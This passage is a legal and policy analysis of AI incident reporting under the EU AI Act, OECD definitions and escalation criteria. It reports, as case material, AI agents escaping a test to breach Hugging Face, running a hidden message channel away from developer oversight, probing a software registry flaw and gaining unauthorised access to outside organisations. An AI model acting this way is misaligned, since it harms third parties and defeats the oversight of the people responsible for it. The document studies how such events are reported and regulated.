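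The third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers say OpenAI agents targeted it in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

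Outsiders exposed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents, which shows a weakness in the deadlines. The deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that doesn't notice one hasn't missed a deadline. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, writes that the activity was discovered about two months later, after an unrelated outage caused by unusually heavy model traffic. Signatories of the Code promise to look for incidents, including in media reports, social media posts and research papers. A company that looked carelessly could be breaking that promise, but this would be much harder to prove than a late report.

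### Are unreleased models covered?

Küsters, who works on digitalisation at the think tank cep, argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The affected model was unreleased and the test was internal, while the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that the AI Office has no clear reporting channel for such a case. The gap is structural because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. In aviation, by comparison, independent accident investigation covers test flights as well as commercial ones.

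The Act's definitions support this argument. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains how three of them combine. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company that has never released a model is therefore not its "provider", and arguably has no general-purpose model in the Act's sense either.

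Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. They argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. There are good grounds for both claims.

The simplest case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was its provider and had to report serious incidents involving it. The tested version ran without its usual filters, but that would not remove the duty to report. In the Code, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safety measures, and the European Commission does not treat different stages of a model's development as different models. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the breach, but the definition also covers harm that a model leads to *indirectly*, so a smaller part could be enough.

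A broader argument for covering incidents before release rests on the model's lifecycle. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main phase in which a model acquires its general abilities, and to include all later development by the provider, before and after release. Signatories of the Code commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Article 55 itself requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

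It is also unclear how far the testing exemption extends. It covers testing as an activity, and breaking into an uninvolved company's servers is not obviously part of a test, even if the agents were trying to pass one. But the break-in resulted directly from a test, and the legislators may have meant the exemption to cover whatever happens during one.

Only the last of these arguments has much force for a model that the company never releases. The Commission applies its lifecycle duties to models that reach the market at some point, and a purely internal model never does. However, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify, but one that is only run on a cybersecurity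 test probably wouldn't.

Bastians and Herbosch therefore seem right on both counts. The July breach was reportable if a marketed model took part in it, whereas the same breach by an unreleased model alone might not be. This line is odd, because the danger to Hugging Face was the same either way. It is odder still for models the company plans to release later. If a breach becomes reportable only when the model is released months afterwards, nobody can tell at the time whether the five-day deadline has started. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the matter through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle it, since a company may report an incident without conceding that it had to.

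### Does misbehaviour without harm count?

The wiki raises a different problem, which would remain even if every model were covered. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage. TNW observes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but without any concrete consequence.

The text strongly supports excluding such events. Each of the four harms in Article 3(49) counts only if it actually occurs, and the legislators dropped the wording that would have covered near misses. Under the Code, a cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if it hurts no one, but it must be an actual breach and a serious one. The agents' takeover of the wiki would be a breach if they defeated its access controls, but hardly if they only posted on a site that anyone can edit. In the RubyGems case, an attempt to exploit a flaw would look like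 a breach if it succeeded and a near miss if it failed.

The case for inclusion rests on the purpose of reporting. A regulator can learn more about the risk of losing control of AI from agents that set up a message channel outside their developer's view for two months than from many events that do cause damage. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting should be based on what is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of a risk, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safety measures. That is a good argument for amending the law but a weak reading of the present definition, because it would leave the words "leads to" with almost no effect.

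California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold for most events. They share one definition of the "critical safety incident" that AI developers must report. Three of its four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum, and the other requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably fits none of the four. According to GovAI, Californian officials have said the breach did not meet their state's threshold.

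For now, companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, while governments demand change, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observed at the end of November in *AI Goes Off Script*. In mid-September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with further cases. Such a framework can lead a company to disclose more than the Act requires, but the company can also change it.

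### The Commission's response

The Commission has so far responded by requesting information. On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests to providers of the most advanced models. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the requests focus on systemic risk.

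At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report of 14 October, links them to two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Euronews, the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These requests may be the August ones or a second round.

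Such a request puts the company under pressure, because the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information. The AI Office can therefore learn a good deal about an incident without first proving that the company had to report it. The request does not imply that the company broke the law, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

Whether the European Commission could fine OpenAI for missing reports is harder to say, because all three incidents there began before the Commission had the power to impose fines. But the reporting duty already applied, and the Commission said in its guidelines that it would enforce all the obligations against providers who were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A report due in July and still missing in August could fall under that policy. In the wiki case, whether a fine is possible depends on when OpenAI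 learned what its agents were doing and when it told the AI Office.

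## How does the OECD define AI incidents, and how does that differ from EU law?

The OECD's May 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which AI causes harm and an "AI hazard" as an event in which it could. The OECD wants countries to share a vocabulary, but the definitions are not binding, and each country decides which incidents and hazards to deal with.

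The paper builds on an earlier OECD survey, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023), which compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Most of them define incidents by actual harm, potential harm or both, and the OECD based its own terms on that distinction.

### The five terms

- An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which AI causes harm, whether directly or indirectly. The harm can stem from how people develop or use a system or from a malfunction, and more than one system may play a part. It may be to people's health, property, communities or the environment. It may also consist of a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.
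- A serious AI incident involves a graver form of one of these harms, such as a death.
- An AI disaster is a serious AI incident so disruptive that a community or society may struggle to cope with its own resources.
- An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses belong here.
- A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster.

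The OECD sets no minimum amount of harm for an ordinary AI incident, and it interprets the kinds of harm broadly. Harm to health includes harm to mental health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation can count as breaches of fundamental rights. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property.

### The two definitions of a serious incident

The two texts resemble each other because the OECD worked from the draft AI Act, and a European Commission official co-chaired its expert group. The OECD's phrase "management and operation" comes from that draft.

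| Element | EU AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | "event, circumstance or series of events" involving the "development, use or malfunction" of "one or more AI systems" |
| Link to the harm | "directly or indirectly leads to" | The same |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to "a person's health" | Death, or serious harm to the health of "a person or groups of people" |
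| Critical infrastructure | "serious and irreversible disruption" of "management or operation" | "serious and irreversible disruption" of "management and operation" |
| Rights | "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | "serious violation of human rights", or "serious breach" of laws protecting "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights" |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to "property or the environment" | Serious harm to "property, communities or the environment" |

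The OECD definition includes harm to "groups" and "communities", which matters when AI harms many people slightly. A chatbot that slightly worsens the mental health of a million users could seriously harm them as a group without seriously harming any one of them, and point (a) of the EU definition requires serious harm to an individual. The word "communities" also extends the OECD definition to damage to elections in countries that do not treat elections as critical infrastructure.

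The OECD's addition of labour and intellectual property rights probably makes less difference than it seems to, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects intellectual property and fair working conditions. An infringement of EU law in either area may therefore fall under point (c). But the OECD also counts breaches of purely national law, which the EU definition does not.

The OECD's threshold for rights violations is higher than the Act's literal wording but lower than the Commission's reading of it. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail because a face-recognition system wrongly linked him to a theft in Louisiana. That is surely a serious violation of human rights, so the case would count under the OECD's definition. In the EU, the same case would meet the Act's literal wording if it infringed an EU-law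 obligation that protects fundamental rights, but it would fail the Commission's "large scale" test.

The OECD and the EU also differ greatly on financial loss. The same article describes a woman who paid €830,000 to fraudsters after deepfake videos convinced her she was in contact with Brad Pitt. The OECD treats her loss as harm to property. The Commission's test is whether damaged property can still serve its purpose, which makes little sense for stolen money. For the same reason, the fuel-price rises that Fernández Ashman and colleagues attribute to interacting algorithms could be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, but they match none of the EU's four harms.

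The OECD also includes harm from deliberate misuse and from a system's development. For the latter, it gives the example of a company that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Under the OECD's definition, it therefore doesn't matter whether the models that broke into Hugging Face were already on the market, the question that makes the breach so hard to classify under EU law. The definition can be this broad because it neither requires companies to report incidents nor exposes them to fines.

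### One fault in a power grid

Suppose an AI system that balances a regional electricity grid develops a fault.

| What happens | EU AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer catches the fault in time | Not a serious incident | AI hazard, or serious AI hazard if the fault could plausibly have destroyed a substation |
| The region loses power for six hours, nobody is hurt, and the operator fully restores the service | Not a serious incident, because the disruption was reversible | AI incident |
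| The fault destroys a substation that will take years to replace | Serious incident under point (b) | Serious AI incident, or AI disaster if the region may be unable to cope |

The OECD's label for the six-hour blackout is the least certain. A blackout in a large city could count as "serious harm to communities", which doesn't have to be irreversible, and that would make it a serious AI incident. The OECD leaves that judgement to each country.

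Even the destroyed substation might not require a report under Article 73 if the Commission's broad reading of the exemption for critical infrastructure is right.

### The common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a form, based on its definitions, that governments can use for voluntary or mandatory incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws on 88 possible questions from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its own incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-governmental group. It keeps 29 of them, ten because they appeared in at least three sources and 19 to fill gaps.

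Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The optional items include the date, the country, the AI system's name and the company behind it. They also cover who was affected, how autonomous the system was, and whether the training data or an interaction between several systems contributed to the incident. Making these items optional makes reporting easier for a victim who knows little about the technology, but it also makes it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Countries may make more of the items mandatory.

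To report severity, the person filling in the form chooses from the OECD's five terms or writes in another answer. The form has no instructions for telling an incident from a serious incident.

The OECD's reporting framework is meant to complement national reporting laws. *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists it as non-binding. The European Commission says it seeks to align reporting under the AI Act with the OECD's work "wherever possible". Aligning the forms should be much easier than aligning the duties, since anyone may use the OECD's form, whereas Article 73 of the Act applies mainly to providers.

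### The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The OECD also applies its terms to the news. Its monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens to events that mention AI:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
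2. The same two models classify each news article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, selected by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

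The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. They seem to be getting more media attention, but their share of all AI news has fallen. The daily rate is unclear because the methodology page gives an average of about 10 new incidents or hazards in one place and 30 in another.

These figures measure press coverage rather than harm. The OECD does not verify the articles and accepts that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. The monitor collects coverage of an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a slowly developing story can be counted several times. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage is rising while others' is falling. A theme's share may fall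 simply because journalists have turned to other topics.

The labels do not always match the definitions either. In one entry from December 2026, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a fraudster who had used AI-generated images. Nobody lost money, so under the OECD's definitions this looks like a near miss and therefore a hazard, but the monitor lists it as an incident. Some entries listed as hazards are only warnings, such as a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Two entries from 4 December appear to cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

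The OECD's AI-written explanations for classifying events as incidents can be unreliable, as its two entries on the Hugging Face breach show. The explanation in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classes the breach as an incident on the ground that it disrupted critical infrastructure. But the entry describes no interruption of service, and it lists economic and reputational harm but not the infrastructure category. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* instead cites harm to property and "the AI ecosystem". Harm to property is the better ground, because the OECD's definition of it includes a company's financial and reputational losses.

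The breach also appears in an entry of 4 December, which summarises news reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The monitor labels that entry an incident too, although the news was a regulator's response to earlier events. The OECD warns against reporting anything in the monitor as the OECD's official view. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but a regulator could not safely rely on its labels or count its entries to estimate how often AI causes harm.

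### Should companies have to report near misses?

The best argument for reporting near misses is that they can reveal the same faults as accidents before anyone gets hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and to banking, where banks use near misses in managing risk. They found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses.

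They also argue that AI developers are often the only people who can see a danger at this stage, and have the least incentive to disclose it. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model's parameters but never learn what the thief does with them. If developers have to report only confirmed harm, the authorities may hear of the theft too late to prevent harm.

Other EU law already covers potential harm. Under NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, an incident can be significant if it is merely "capable of causing" severe disruption to a service.

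The main argument against requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. The Commission worried that minor infringements of rights would lead to a flood of needless reports, and that concern applies at least as strongly to near misses. An AI system's misreading of a scan that a radiologist corrects is arguably a near miss, and a busy hospital might see several in a day. The OECD's hazard category is broader still, since it includes circumstances as well as events. The category is useful for research, but a legal duty to report every AI hazard would be unworkable.

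A regulator could collect near misses without requiring companies to report them all under Article 73. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes reporting for learning from reporting for accountability, and finds that few systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting their mistakes voluntarily. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, each for a different group of aviation workers. A similar programme for AI could collect everyday near misses, while the law required reports only of a few especially dangerous kinds. The regulator would still have to choose those kinds, and a company might report something voluntarily that it should have reported under the law.

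### How serious is "serious"?

Neither scheme defines "serious" in a way a company can reliably measure. The OECD calls seriousness "highly context-dependent" and left the definition for further discussion. The Commission's draft relies mostly on examples.

Gomez and colleagues are particularly critical of point (c). To apply it, a company would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of an infringement in its own data. They make a similar objection to "serious harm to a person's health", but it is less convincing now that the Commission has proposed examples. A hospital stay is easy to recognise, but the developer may never hear about it, which is the greater difficulty.

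Numerical thresholds would make the rules clearer but can leave large gaps. One category in California's law, SB 53, depends on a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both figures. DORA, the EU's law on IT incidents in finance, uses several smaller thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000. Thresholds like these would suit disruptions of infrastructure and could help define the Commission's term "large scale". They are a poor fit for a wrongful arrest, because the harm to one person is what makes it serious.

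### Which incidents need an international response?

National reports are of limited use if an incident spreads across borders and governments don't know when to involve one another. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes expert talks that built on the OECD's monitoring work to discuss what institutions preparedness requires. A proposal from April 2026 tries to settle which incidents should go to other countries. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, summarise its eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

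1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military AI?
3. Did the AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's parameters leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation at once, before anyone confirms harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
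5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach either of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other developers or countries share?

The possible results are to escalate the incident, alert other countries, or take no international action. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

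The fourth criterion addresses a weakness in the EU definition, which has no rule for adding up small harms. At the peak of the incident, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour for users. One image might count as a moderate harm, but the researchers judged the pattern severe enough to escalate. The OECD also accepts that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but it gives no method for deciding when they have.

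The test is limited evidence because the researchers applied their own criteria to cases they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. They also report that the Grok case did not reach the fourth level in any single category of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. Its escalation therefore depended on their judgement of the combined harm, although measurable thresholds should reduce the need for such judgement.

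The third criterion needs a clearer definition too. The Hugging Face breach looks like a loss of developer control and would probably go straight to escalation, whether or not the models were on the market. Yet in the researchers' own example from the "loss of control" category, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and the incident led only to an alert.

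Some harms have no clear beginning or end, and none of these schemes handles them well. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A regulator would learn nothing new from the report if that figure were always reportable, but it would never hear of the problem if no single conversation were serious enough to report. Gomez and colleagues would have companies report an abnormal rise in the rate, much as banks escalate fraud losses that exceed a set tolerance. Developers would then have to measure the same thing continuously. For now, OpenAI has published figures on signs of mental-health problems, while Anthropic has studied how often its model might "disempower" users, and the two cannot be meaningfully compared.
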